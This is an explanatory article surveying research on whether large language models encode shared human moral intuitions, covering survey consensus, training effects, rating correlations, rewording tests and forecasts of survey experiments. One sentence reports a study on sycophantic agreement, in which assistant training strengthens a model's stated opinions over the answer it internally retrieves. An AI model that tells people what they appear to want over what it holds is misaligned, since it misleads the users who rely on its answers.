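# Do large language models encode shared human intuitions, and how reliable is the consensus they encode?

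## What a shared intuition is and how a language model could learn one

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage will continue. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of text written by many people, including web pages, books, encyclopedias and forum threads. When asked whether an act is wrong, a price is fair or a stone will sink, a model often gives the answer that most people would give. Psychologists and computer scientists have therefore started to compare models' answers with the results of surveys and experiments on human judgment. They are interested partly because surveys are slow and expensive, but a model can stand in for a survey only if it has stored people's common judgments without too much distortion.

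Suppose someone secretly reads a friend's diary. We can ask three questions about this: whether it seems wrong to a particular person, whether most people would say it is wrong, and whether it really is wrong. The answers may differ. Someone who grew up in a house without private papers may see nothing wrong with it while nine in ten of her neighbours object, and those neighbours could in principle be mistaken. Comparing a model with a survey bears only on what most people would say. Whether wide agreement is evidence of moral truth is a separate dispute in ethics.

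### Intuitions and conclusions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) describes intuitions as mental states or events in which a proposition seems true. Its examples include logic (if not-not-p, then p) and ethics (torturing a sentient being for fun is wrong). *Intuitions, philosophical appeals to* (Pust, 2017) reports near-universal agreement that an intuition is a mental state whose content is a proposition, but philosophers disagree about what kind of state it is. David Lewis thought intuitions were simply opinions. Others count only beliefs that a person has not consciously inferred from another belief. George Bealer treats an intuition as a seeming, a distinct kind of conscious episode that need not lead to belief.

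The main argument for Bealer's side comes from paradoxes. A person who has worked out which premise of a paradox is false often still finds that premise intuitive, even though she doesn't believe it, much as two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after she has measured them.

For comparisons with survey data, it is enough to define an intuition as a judgment that seems true to someone considering a case and that she has not inferred from stated reasons. Suppose a surgeon could secretly kill one healthy visitor and use her organs to save five patients. Most readers of this standard case in moral philosophy immediately judge that the surgeon must not do it. Someone else reaches the opposite conclusion by argument, starting from the principle that the right act is whichever produces the most well-being and counting five lives against one. Philosophers use the immediate judgment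 to test the principle, which only makes sense if the judgment does not depend on the principle.

A person may simply see that reading a friend's diary is wrong, or she may reach the same conclusion by reasoning that the friend has not consented and would be hurt. Neither a ticked survey box nor a model's one-word answer shows which way the judgment was reached. A model can be compared with people even if nothing *seems* true to it, because it could still store the content of their intuitions, including which propositions seem true to people and how widely those intuitions are shared.

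### Whose consensus, and when

A survey can record a shared intuition as a response distribution, which is the share of a population that chooses each possible answer. The consensus level is the share that chooses the most common answer. On a yes-or-no question, it ranges from 50% (an even split) to 100%.

Neither number can be interpreted without knowing the population and the exact question. The polling company YouGov (2021) asked 5,822 US adults whether they would read their partner's diary without permission. No answer drew more than 61%. That figure measures consensus among US adults in March 2021 about what they would do with a partner's diary. It doesn't estimate how many people think it is wrong to read a friend's diary, because people can expect to read a diary and still think it wrong.

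A consensus may differ between populations and change over time. For *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies in 2023 and 2024. Participants rated, on a six-point scale, how appropriate 15 behaviours are in 10 situations, such as laughing in a library or kissing in a job interview. The ranking of the 150 combinations was similar in almost every society, but societies that put care and liberty ahead of purity and loyalty rated the behaviours as more appropriate overall.

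Eriksson and colleagues also compared 12 of the behaviours with ratings from about twenty years earlier. The rating for crying rose in all 22 societies, by an average of 0.56 of a scale step. Average ratings fell by 0.34 for flirting and 0.31 for arguing. The recent sample had a mean age of 27, and at least 55% were students, so the survey, though very broad, describes young people and students better than others.

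A language model learns from text written in many countries and decades, so any consensus it encodes doesn't clearly belong to one population or date. Researchers choose both when they choose a survey to compare the model with.

### How predicting words could store a judgment

Developers begin by collecting text, often trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). In pretraining, the program takes a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It then receives the token that actually came next, and an automatic procedure nudges the program's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that the real token would have had a higher probability. This repeats across the whole collection. Formally, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues explain in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), training maximises

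L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where uᵢ is a token, k is the number of preceding tokens the program can use, and Θ stands for the parameters. The result is a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict text.

A language model can learn common moral judgments because they help it predict text, even though nothing in the training formula concerns morality. Suppose a letter to an advice column begins "I read my best friend's diary while she was out, and now I feel". *Guilty* is more likely to come next than *proud*, and a model that has learned this makes smaller prediction errors. The same pattern appears in novels and forum arguments when someone opens another person's letters or searches their phone. Parameters that capture what these passages have in common, a breach of privacy followed by disapproval, improve many predictions at once. The model can then use them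 to produce a judgment about a case that appears nowhere in the training text, such as reading a flatmate's browser history.

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes most outputs as recombinations of patterns from many sources but acknowledges that models also reproduce some text verbatim. If the training text contained the test questions or people's answers to them, a problem called training-data leakage, a model's answers may match the survey results because of memorization.

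A base model learns a conditional distribution, meaning how likely each continuation is given what came before, so Lin also rejects the popular picture of a model as the average of the internet. Disapproval is likely to follow the diary sentence in a letter to an advice column, but that likelihood changes in a thread of suspicious husbands. Any answer is one sample from such a distribution, and the company running the model decides how to sample. If it always takes the most probable token, the output will sound more uniform than the distribution is.

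### What text leaves out

A language model learns its probabilities from text, which represents people unequally. Someone who posts daily may contribute thousands of posts, while many people contribute nothing. Developers then give extra weight to sources they consider good, such as Wikipedia and books. They also delete duplicates, which further weakens the link between how often a view appears and how many people hold it. Automatic filters for offensive language can also remove harmless text in dialects such as African American English, as van Duijn and colleagues point out.

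People leave shared knowledge unsaid and write at length about the unusual, which linguists call reporting bias. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) connects this bias with models' difficulty telling likely events from unlikely ones, since unlikely events get so much of the coverage. Models do better with impossible events, correctly giving them low probability, because these are nearly absent from text.

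People rarely write about ordinary good conduct, such as walking past someone's diary without opening it, so text probably gives a distorted picture of morals too. The distortion is probably worse for how often people do something than for how others judge it, since stories about snooping tend to include disapproval of it. Still, text rarely states the most basic rules explicitly. To build *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), a collection of everyday norms, researchers had to ask crowd workers to write the rules out, as if explaining acceptable conduct to a five-year-old. The workers produced 292,000 rules of thumb from 104,000 situations. The collection records how widely held each rule is separately from how good or bad people judge the act.

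Larger models may close part of the gap. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested models on the typical colours of objects, which people seldom bother to state. Earlier work had found that small models such as GPT-2 exaggerated the reporting bias in their training text. Liu and colleagues concluded that the much larger GPT-3 and PaLM could overcome some forms of it. But colour is an easy case. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) found that, for models trained on captioned images, more data and larger size alone did not improve the kinds of reasoning that reporting bias harms, though this could change at much larger sizes. We therefore can't assume that size alone will teach a model the judgments people find too obvious to write down.

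### What assistant training changes

Hardly anyone outside research uses a base model. Developers turn it into a chatbot through further training, here called assistant training. They first train it on examples of instructions with good responses. Then, in one standard method, people compare alternative answers, and developers train a second program to approximate those preferences. The developers then adjust the language model to favor answers that this program scores highly. Another AI model may make some of the comparisons instead of people.

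Lin argues that there is no neutral record of what humanity thinks beneath a model's assistant training. During pretraining, the model absorbs the norms and omissions of its sources, and assistant training then changes the same parameters that hold its knowledge. A chatbot's answer about diary-reading may therefore reflect the people who wrote the text, the raters and company policy, and the answer alone does not show how much each contributed.

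*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on the net effect of assistant training. It tested how closely 45 models could reproduce the distributions of human responses in 20 datasets. The models included 13 pairs of a base model and its assistant-trained version. On questions where people largely agree, assistant training improved the match by up to 40 points on a scale where 100 is perfect. The gain shrank steadily as people disagreed more, and the base models did better on the most divided questions, those with a normalised entropy above about 0.8. Normalised entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the answers are evenly spread, and a yes-or-no question reaches 0.8 at a split of roughly 76 to 24.

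Hu and colleagues explain the pattern by what each stage of training rewards. Pretraining rewards a model for giving some probability to each of the ways people actually continue a text, while preference tuning only requires it to find one answer that raters like. Some of the difference between the base and assistant-trained models may come from how the researchers measured their distributions. They read the base models' distributions from the probabilities of the answer letters, but had the assistant-trained models state percentages in words because that format worked much better for them.

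### Three senses of "encode"

To claim that a model encodes an intuition can mean three things.

- **It gives the common answer.** Asked whether reading the diary is wrong, the model answers yes, as most people do.
- **It can predict the common answer.** Asked what percentage of American adults would call it wrong, the model comes close to the survey figure.
- **Its internal states carry the information.** A researcher who inspects the numbers inside the model while it processes the question can recover the common verdict from them, whatever the model then writes.

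An anthropologist can predict a village's verdict without sharing it, and language models show a similar gap between describing people's answers and answering as people do. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, studied the use of models as stand-ins for survey respondents, in which researchers describe an invented person in the prompt, collect an answer, and repeat. On more than half the items of a public-opinion benchmark, the assistant-trained models gave the same answer every time for the same invented person, where real people of that description would vary. When Jang and colleagues instead asked a model to describe the whole distribution of responses, the error against the human data fell by more than half. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) calls answering as people do "emulation" and describing how they answer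 "estimation".

A model can encode an answer that differs from the one it gives. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared a base model with its assistant-trained version and found that the later training barely changed the components that retrieve an answer but strengthened those that carry a stated opinion. A wrong answer from a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the right one.

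### Measuring agreement

How well a model matches people also depends on how the match is measured. In an invented example, 100 people rate four acts from 0 (not wrong at all) to 10 (extremely wrong) and say whether each act is wrong, yes or no. A model rates the same acts.

| Act | People who call it wrong | Majority label | People's mean rating | Model's rating | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
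| Reading a friend's diary in secret | 90% | wrong | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Dropping a friend for a better invitation | 65% | wrong | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Praising a gift one dislikes | 40% | not wrong | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Giving that gift to someone else | 20% | not wrong | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The correlation, r, ranges from -1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of ratings follow a straight line. Here it is exactly 1, because the model's rating rises by two points for each extra point from the people. The calculation divides out the spread of each set of ratings, so doubling the spread does not change r. The absolute difference, which is how far the model's rating is from the human one in either direction, does reflect the doubled spread. The model is off by 1.5 points on average, too harsh on the bad acts and too lenient on the mild ones.

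*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) compared models with lay people on legal questions about what is reasonable. Certain models reproduced the structure of the human judgments but gave different scores, and often enlarged or shrank the effects. On negligence, they responded to social norms even more strongly than people did. A high correlation with human scores supports the claim that a model ranks acts as people do, but it doesn't show that a 9 from the model means the same as a 9 from a person.

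The majority label is the answer that most respondents gave, and many tests measure how often a model reproduces it. If a rating above 5 means "wrong", the invented model scores four out of four. But this score gives the diary, where 90 people in 100 agree, the same weight as the unwanted gift, where only 60 do, and it counts the 40 who disagree about the gift as mistaken.

Comparing response distributions takes those 40 people into account. Suppose the model answers the yes-or-no question a hundred times for each case and gives the majority label every time. The total variation distance, half the sum of the gaps between the two sets of shares, is 10 percentage points for the diary (90 and 10 against 100 and 0) and 40 for the gift. A model can therefore match every majority label and still be badly wrong about how far people agree. Hu and colleagues based their scale on this distance. A score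 of 100 means that a model reproduces the human shares exactly, and 0 means that it does no better than giving every answer an equal share. The best of their 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, scored 40.8, and ten scored below zero.

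## Moral ratings of short scenarios: a close correlation and its limits

Moral psychologists often study intuitions with very short scenarios. Participants read that someone yells at a waiter, steals a parking space or pulls a stranger out of the path of a car, and rate the act on a scale, commonly from -4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). Researchers then average the ratings. A one-sentence scenario requires little deliberation, so these averages are about as close as a survey can get to a record of quick judgments.

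*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) compared people's moral ratings of 464 scenarios from five earlier papers with ratings by GPT-3.5. The version used was text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The model's ratings correlated with the human averages at r = 0.95, so a linear fit accounts for about 90% of the variation in either set of ratings (r² ≈ 0.90). The team had initially doubted that language models could capture human judgments. Older models had reached 0.79, and only on the coarser task of classifying acts as immoral or not.

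The prompt to GPT-3.5 began with 16 other scenarios and their ratings, a technique known as few-shot prompting. Such examples don't change the model's parameters, but they indicate what sort of answer the researcher wants and roughly how people use the scale. Dillion and colleagues also ran leakage checks to make sure the model had not simply memorized the 464 scenarios. A model can pass such a check and still have been trained on thousands of passages about very similar acts, so the checks don't show how it would rate a case that resembles those acts only on the surface.

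In one of the five sets, the correlation stayed above 0.93 when the team compared the model separately with men, women and different age groups. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because these groups mostly agree about which of these acts are good or bad, so a model that matches one group will nearly match the others.

Dillion and colleagues named two kinds of case where GPT-3.5's ratings differed from people's. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not. GPT-3.5 also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. The team suspected that two intuitions compete in each case, loyalty to one's team with good sportsmanship in the first, and the wrong of killing with the duty to protect comrades and country in the second. They guessed that the model did so well elsewhere because most moral judgments depend on a few features that a text usually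 makes obvious, such as whether someone acted on purpose, whether the act caused damage, and whether the victim was vulnerable.

They called the result an anecdote and advised psychologists to let model data shift their expectations only slightly. They also pointed out that one model can stand in for only one participant, because it tends to reduce many people's opinions to a single common one.

### Ranking acts and rating them

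Matthew Grizzard of Ohio State University and his colleagues wrote one of the five papers that supplied the scenarios. Grizzard later led a retest, which Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarises. His team collected ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations from 940 people and compared the averages with predictions from text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They preregistered the study, fixing their plan before they collected the data. The correlation was again almost perfect, but the models' ratings differed clearly from the human average on 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

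Both results can hold at once because stretching the scale does not change r, as in the earlier example of the diary and the unwanted gift. Suppose people's average ratings of four acts are -3, -1, 1 and 2, and a model's ratings are 1.3 times as large, at -3.9, -1.3, 1.3 and 2.6. The correlation is again exactly 1, but the absolute differences are 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, which average 0.525. The model rates the bad acts too low and the good ones too high, so the signed errors nearly cancel, with an average of -0.075. A researcher who checked only whether the model was too harsh or too lenient overall would therefore find almost nothing wrong.

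Someone who only wants to know which of two acts people consider worse can ignore the stretching, but it is a problem for someone who wants a set of acts that people find mildly wrong, since the model may rate many of them as seriously wrong.

In the retest, the models also gave few distinct scores. Across the 60 situations, one used only nine and the other 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. Averaging explains part of this difference, because a mean over hundreds of people can fall almost anywhere on the scale, while a single person answering in whole numbers from -4 to 4 has only nine options. The ties are still a problem for anyone who uses a model in place of the human average, because the model gives the same score to situations that people rate clearly differently.

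A model's ratings can correlate closely with human ratings and still miss the main contrast in an experiment. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked models to judge the character of a physician who discovers that a colleague is billing for services never provided. In the four versions of the scenario, the physician keeps quiet, reports the fraud inside the hospital, tells the authorities or goes to the press. The four average ratings from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, correlated with the human ones at 0.92, but a correlation that high is easy to get with only four averages to compare. The model gave the silent physician 4.09 and the one who went to the press 4.08 on a six-point scale, whereas people rated the physician's character 1.23 points higher, on average, when he reported the fraud than when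 he kept quiet.

### Changing a few words

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) raised a more basic objection in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They argue that a machine-learning system can be expected to do well on inputs that resemble its training data. For a language model, inputs resemble each other when they contain similar strings of words, but two sentences can share nearly all their words and mean opposite things. Schröder and colleagues therefore predicted that small rewordings that greatly alter meaning would change people's ratings much more than models' ratings.

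To test this, they took 30 of the 464 scenarios and edited them all to begin with "Person X". Then they wrote a second version of each, sometimes by changing a single letter. For example, a man who cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him" now does it "to shave him". Each of 374 Americans rated either the originals or the rewordings, so no participant could compare the two. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B rated both versions, as did Centaur, a version of the same Llama model further trained on the results of psychology experiments. People and models received the same instructions, including a warning that some behaviours might seem bizarre and that surprising words were not errors. The models also saw a few rated examples, as in 2023, and answered each query ten times.

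The 2023 result held up on the original wording. Ratings from GPT-4o-mini, a model from July 2024, correlated with people's at 0.99. But that figure looks much less impressive given the item ratings that Schröder and colleagues published. Of the 30 original acts, 16 are plainly good and 14 plainly bad, and none has a human average within 1.9 points of neutral. A rule that gave every good act one score and every bad act another would also correlate with the human averages at 0.99.

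Within the two groups, GPT-4o-mini did much worse. Its ratings correlate with people's at 0.56 for the 14 bad acts and -0.09 for the 16 good acts, so they are essentially useless for predicting which good acts people admire more. These figures are rough because the groups are small and the human averages within each are close together. Still, nearly all of the 0.99 correlation comes from telling good acts from bad ones. The 464 scenarios from 2023 may well include more acts of middling severity, which would make their 0.95 correlation stronger evidence of agreement with people than the 0.99 here.

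The same ratings show the stretching that Grizzard's team found. GPT-4o-mini's rating was more extreme than the human average on 29 of the 30 original acts. On average, its ratings were 3.77 points from neutral and people's were 2.88. The ratio is 1.31, so the factor in the worked example above is realistic. Dividing all of GPT-4o-mini's ratings by 1.31 would reduce the mean absolute difference between its ratings and the human averages from 0.89 points to 0.37.

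No such correction helps with the reworded acts. These are some of them, with the average ratings before and after the change:

| Act, with the original and the changed words | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release *wrongfully* / *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 → -1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill *stray cats* / *rats* | -2.78 → 1.24 | -3.96 → -1.59 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to *shame* / *shave* him | -2.94 → 0.48 | -3.90 → -3.82 |
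| Finding an expensive briefcase and looking for its *owner* / *key* | 3.36 → -0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Paying off debts before buying *things for oneself* / *food for one's children* | 2.56 → -0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
| *Taking a shortcut* / *running* on a marathon course in order to win | -2.51 → 1.22 | -3.80 → -3.90 |
| Copying a classmate's *answer sheet* / *notes* for a final exam | -2.24 → -1.27 | -3.80 → -2.37 |
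| Closing the lift door before an elderly *neighbour* / *mosquito* gets in | -2.36 → 1.22 | -3.47 → -3.28 |
| Rescuing *an injured kitten from a tree* / *a tree from an injured kitten* | 3.05 → 0.80 | 3.78 → 3.61 |

Across all 30 pairs, rewording the acts changed people's ratings by 2.20 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. On eight of the pairs, the average human rating crossed from one side of neutral to the other, but the model's never did. The correlation between the model's ratings and people's fell from 0.99 for the original acts to 0.53 for the reworded ones. The model's ratings of the original acts correlated about as well with people's ratings of the reworded ones, at 0.52.

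Some of that fall is a statistical effect of the new items. People rated 23 of the 30 reworded acts within 1.5 points of neutral, so the human averages were much closer together than before. With a narrower spread, errors of the same size lower the correlation more. But the errors also grew, and the mean absolute difference between GPT-4o-mini's ratings and people's tripled from 0.89 to 2.78 points.

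Among the other models, rewording moved GPT-3.5's ratings by 0.75 points on average, Llama's by 1.18 and Centaur's by 1.25. Their correlations with people's ratings of the reworded acts were 0.46, 0.64 and 0.61, so Centaur's extra training on human answers made little difference. Schröder and colleagues also tested whether one line could relate original ratings to reworded ones for both people and a model, using Llama and Centaur, the two models closest to people. In both cases, separate lines for people and the model fitted significantly better.

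This does not entirely show that the models respond to wording rather than meaning, because GPT-4o-mini does register some changed words. Its rating of trap-setting rose by 2.37 points when rats replaced stray cats, and its rating of copying rose by 1.43 when notes replaced the answer sheet. Both increases were larger than people's. The model may treat other changed words as slips. Training text contains many typing errors and scrambled phrases, and a model predicts text better if it recovers the probable meaning of a garbled sentence. It could then treat "rightfully convicted" in a sentence about a campaign for prisoners' release as a mistake for the much more common "wrongfully convicted", even though the instructions ruled that out. Nobody has tested this explanation on these items, but it predicts the largest failures where a familiar sentence differs from its usual form by one word.

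### Were the new sentences confusing?

Danica Dillion and Kurt Gray, who were first and last author on the 2023 paper, replied with new colleagues in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They argue that several of the reworded items, such as the tree that needs rescuing from an injured kitten and the elderly mosquito at the lift, make little sense to anyone. If people can't tell what a sentence describes, their average rating of it is unstable, and we can learn little about a model from its failure to match that rating.

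They ran a new test with 72 of the original scenarios and 72 rewritten versions that changed the meaning as well as the wording. The rewrites varied how much the act helped or harmed the other person, how vulnerable that person was, and whether the agent acted on purpose. A sample of 727 people, representative of the United States by age, gender and ethnicity, rated the scenarios, as did four models. The table gives each model's correlation with the average human ratings and its typical error in scale points (root mean squared error).

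| Model | r, original | r, reworded | Typical error, original | Typical error, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 0.97 | 0.89 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| Qwen-3-32B (April 2025) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

All four models did slightly worse on the new wording, but the drop was much smaller than in the earlier test. Their absolute error rose by an average of 0.08 points (95% confidence interval -0.04 to 0.20), so the data are compatible with no increase.

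The participants also rated how confusing they found each scenario and each of the 60 items from the earlier test. The reworded items from Schröder and colleagues averaged 2.70 for confusion, compared with 1.58 for the new rewordings and about 1.45 for both sets of originals. People also disagreed more about the Schröder rewordings, whose ratings had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.66, compared with 1.30 to 1.37 for the other sets. Model error was about half a point higher for each additional point of rated confusion.

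Dillion and colleagues then tested how much confusion contributed to the models' extra error on the earlier rewordings. The models' error was 1.08 points larger on those items than on the matching originals. Adjusting for the difference in rated confusion reduced the gap to 0.63 points, which was still significant. Adjusting for people's disagreement as well reduced it to 0.44 points, which was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that unstable human ratings probably explain much of the poor performance, but that struggling with contested items is itself a real limitation.

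That conclusion is too strong for the data. With only 30 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap runs from -0.21 to 1.08, which includes zero but also extends as high as the original gap. Adjusting for disagreement is also questionable, because people disagree about an item for different reasons. Their ratings may vary because the sentence is unclear or because the act is morally contested, and a good record of common judgment should handle contested acts. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that their measure mixes noise in the human average with real disagreement.

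Noise alone can't explain GPT-4o-mini's misses in the earlier test. About 187 people rated each version of each item. With a standard deviation around 2 points, as in those ratings, the average of 187 people is uncertain by about 0.15 points (2 divided by the square root of 187), but the model missed it by 2.78 points.

A scenario can be absurd without being confusing. Nobody meets an elderly mosquito at a lift, but people sensibly rated shutting it out as mildly good, at 1.22. GPT-4o-mini gave -3.28, close to its rating for shutting out an elderly neighbour. Rescuing a tree from a kitten is a better example for the reply, since it is hard to say what that would involve. But the model's error on that item, 2.81 points, was only about average for the set.

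### The objections that remain

The reply weakens the suspicion that models had merely memorized the original scenarios or their ratings. The 72 new scenarios and their human ratings did not exist when developers trained the four models, and the models' ratings still correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.95. The correlation fell most for GPT-3.5 and very little for the three newer models. Familiarity may partly explain the results on the old scenarios, but it can't be the main explanation.

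It doesn't resolve Grizzard's objection about the scale. Dillion and colleagues report that GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-3-32B showed no significant tendency to rate acts too high or too low overall. But as the worked example shows, a model can make large errors and still get this result if it is too harsh on bad acts and too generous to good ones. The size of the errors is more informative. When the team repeatedly split their human raters into two halves, the halves' averages differed by 0.23 points on a typical scenario, which gives an idea of how closely any two samples of people would agree. The typical errors in the table range from 0.73 to 1.51 points. They are calculated slightly differently, with extra weight on large misses, but this has far too small an effect to explain the gap.

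This objection has a partial remedy. With a correlation of 0.98 on the original scenarios, GPT-5 is unlikely to be misordering many acts, so much of its error there probably comes from how it uses the scale. A researcher can collect human ratings for a few dozen items, estimate the stretching, and correct for it. The correction needs new human data for each model, since Qwen-3-32B made smaller errors than GPT-5 even though its correlation was equal or slightly lower.

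Newer models' ratings also differ in level from people's, at least for a related kind of judgment. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) gave four Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, the case of the physician and the fraudulent colleague and asked about the physician's motives. When he reported the fraud, all four models rated his concern for others higher than people did, by 0.59 to 1.59 points on a six-point scale, and his wish to harm the colleague lower. These ratings are of motives rather than acts, so they don't show how far the models would be off on the 60 situations of the retest, but they give no reason to assume that the problem disappeared with GPT-4o.

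The choice of items also limits what any of these correlations can show. Dillion and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, 36 questions about family life from an international survey and asked it to estimate the average answer in each of 32 countries. Its estimates correlated with the real averages at 0.60. Attitudes to family roles across countries are harder to predict than ratings of short American scenarios, partly because the answers don't fall into two well-separated groups. A correlation near 0.95 therefore depends on the scenarios as well as the model, and it shouldn't be quoted as a measure of the model's grasp of moral opinion in general.

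Schröder and colleagues' objection about meaning holds only in a narrower form than they gave it. Their broad claim, that we shouldn't expect models to follow changes in meaning, doesn't fit the new results. GPT-4o-mini was included in both tests, and on the 2026 rewordings its correlation with people was 0.94 and its typical error barely grew.

But removing the incoherent sentences from the earlier test would leave GPT-4o-mini's two largest errors on the 30 reworded items in place, because both concern clear sentences. The model was off by 5.16 points on an eight-point range for the campaign to release rightfully convicted prisoners, and by 5.12 points for the runner who wants to win a marathon. People disagreed more about the prisoners than about any other reworded item, with a standard deviation of 2.93, perhaps because some misread "rightfully" and others favour releasing many people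 who are guilty. Even so, the human average of -1.35 is uncertain by only about 0.2 points, and the model rated the campaign at 3.81, near the top of the scale.

The two sets of rewordings probably gave such different results because they test different abilities. The 2026 versions vary harm, help, vulnerability and intention, largely the features that the 2023 paper had suggested models detect easily, and could change as much of the sentence as needed. The 2025 versions keep almost every word and often change something else, such as whether a punishment is deserved. A model can do well on the 2026 versions by recognising obvious signs of harm and help, but on the 2025 versions it has to notice that one word changes the meaning of an otherwise familiar sentence. Few real cases are near-copies of a stock example with one word reversed, so the 2026 results are probably the better guide to ordinary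 use. The 2025 results are still important for philosophers and psychologists, who build cases by changing one detail at a time to see which one matters.

It is harder to tell whether the newest models still fail on such items, because the 1.08-point gap on the earlier rewordings combines four models released over nearly two years and could hide an improvement in GPT-5. Newer models did better at predicting how confusing people would find each scenario, which suggests progress. The correlation between predictions and people's ratings was 0.31 for GPT-3.5, 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.81 for GPT-5. A researcher could use a recent model to find unclear sentences before paying people to rate them.

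The models were much worse at predicting their own errors. GPT-5's stated confidence in its moral ratings was uncorrelated with their distance from the human averages (r = -0.02), and GPT-4o-mini was, if anything, more confident when it was further off (r = 0.20). High stated confidence therefore doesn't make an error like the one about the prisoners less likely, and the only dependable check is to ask some people.

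## Predicting survey experiments the model had not read

A model whose ratings of acts are close to people's may have learned how people judge, or it may be repeating what they wrote about similar acts. Survey experiments are a harder test. Researchers randomly split participants into groups, show each group a different text, and ask everyone the same question. The difference between the groups' average answers is the treatment effect. A model can't predict this effect just from knowing the most common opinion, because the effect depends on how much a particular text changes people's answers. The model has to infer that from what it has learned about people, or remember a report of the experiment.

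Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026, *Nature*) collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, covering 469 treatment effects and 119,330 participants. They then tested whether GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could predict the effects.

### From simulated answers to an effect

In an invented experiment on a fee for plastic bags, a control group reads nothing, a treatment group reads a short text about litter in the city's rivers, and everyone rates the fee from 0 to 100. The method has four steps.

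1. Describe an invented American to the model, choosing the descriptions so that together they resemble the population.
2. Give the model the text from one condition and the survey question, and ask how this person would answer.
3. Repeat this for many invented people and for every condition.
4. Average the answers within each condition and subtract:

predicted effect = average answer with the text − average answer without it

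If the simulated averages are 61 with the text and 55 without it, the predicted effect is 6 points. Researchers can compare this prediction with the effect in the real experiment.

GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reanalysed the archive in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* and found r = 0.81 for the 156 comparisons for which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis. A linear fit therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in those effects.

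The model was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, which is a demanding comparison because averaging many people's guesses cancels much of their individual error. The economist Steve Bickley, commenting on the study, points out that combining GPT-4's predictions with human ones worked better than using either alone, so each must contain some information that the other lacks. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested 606 effects from 15 megastudies, very large experiments that compare many treatments at once. The correlations were lower for these effects, but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

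An earlier test on a single large experiment, about emotions, gender and social perceptions, had a similar result. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, found that GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5's forecasts.

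### Learned or remembered

GPT-4's training cutoff, the date its developers stopped collecting training text, came before many studies in the archive were published. Ashokkumar and colleagues could therefore look separately at experiments that had not been published or posted online by then. The correlation remained high for these. In the study's 2024 draft, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.90 for unpublished experiments and 0.85 overall, on a slightly different archive. If GPT-4 had mainly been remembering results, it should have done clearly worse on the unpublished experiments.

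The model may still have read about similar experiments, but so have human experts, and applying old findings to new cases is a large part of forecasting. The check rules out only that the model was recalling the results it was asked to predict.

Without such a check, a researcher can easily be misled. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) tested models on two trials of incentives and nudges for vaccination, in Sweden and Ghana. The most striking successes were GPT-4o's match with the published Swedish estimate and Qwen3 32B's full agreement with the Ghanaian results. Those were also the two cases in which the published papers might have been in the models' training data. OLMo 2 is more useful here because its developers have released its training data, which contain the Swedish paper but not the Ghanaian one. Adding participants simulated by OLMo 2 models to the Ghanaian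 trial produced no detectable gain. Two trials with imprecise results can't settle much, but they show why a good match with a published result is weak evidence by itself. The paper recommends registering a model's predictions before a trial begins.

The best evidence on recent models comes from economics. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans that researchers had registered for their studies, nearly all randomised trials, and had them forecast the effects without web access. Vivalt counted only results that first became public after each model's cutoff, and also asked the models whether they remembered any results. They reported none for the 39 papers that passed the date check, but did recognise some results from papers excluded because of earlier disclosures, so the question could catch at least some leakage.

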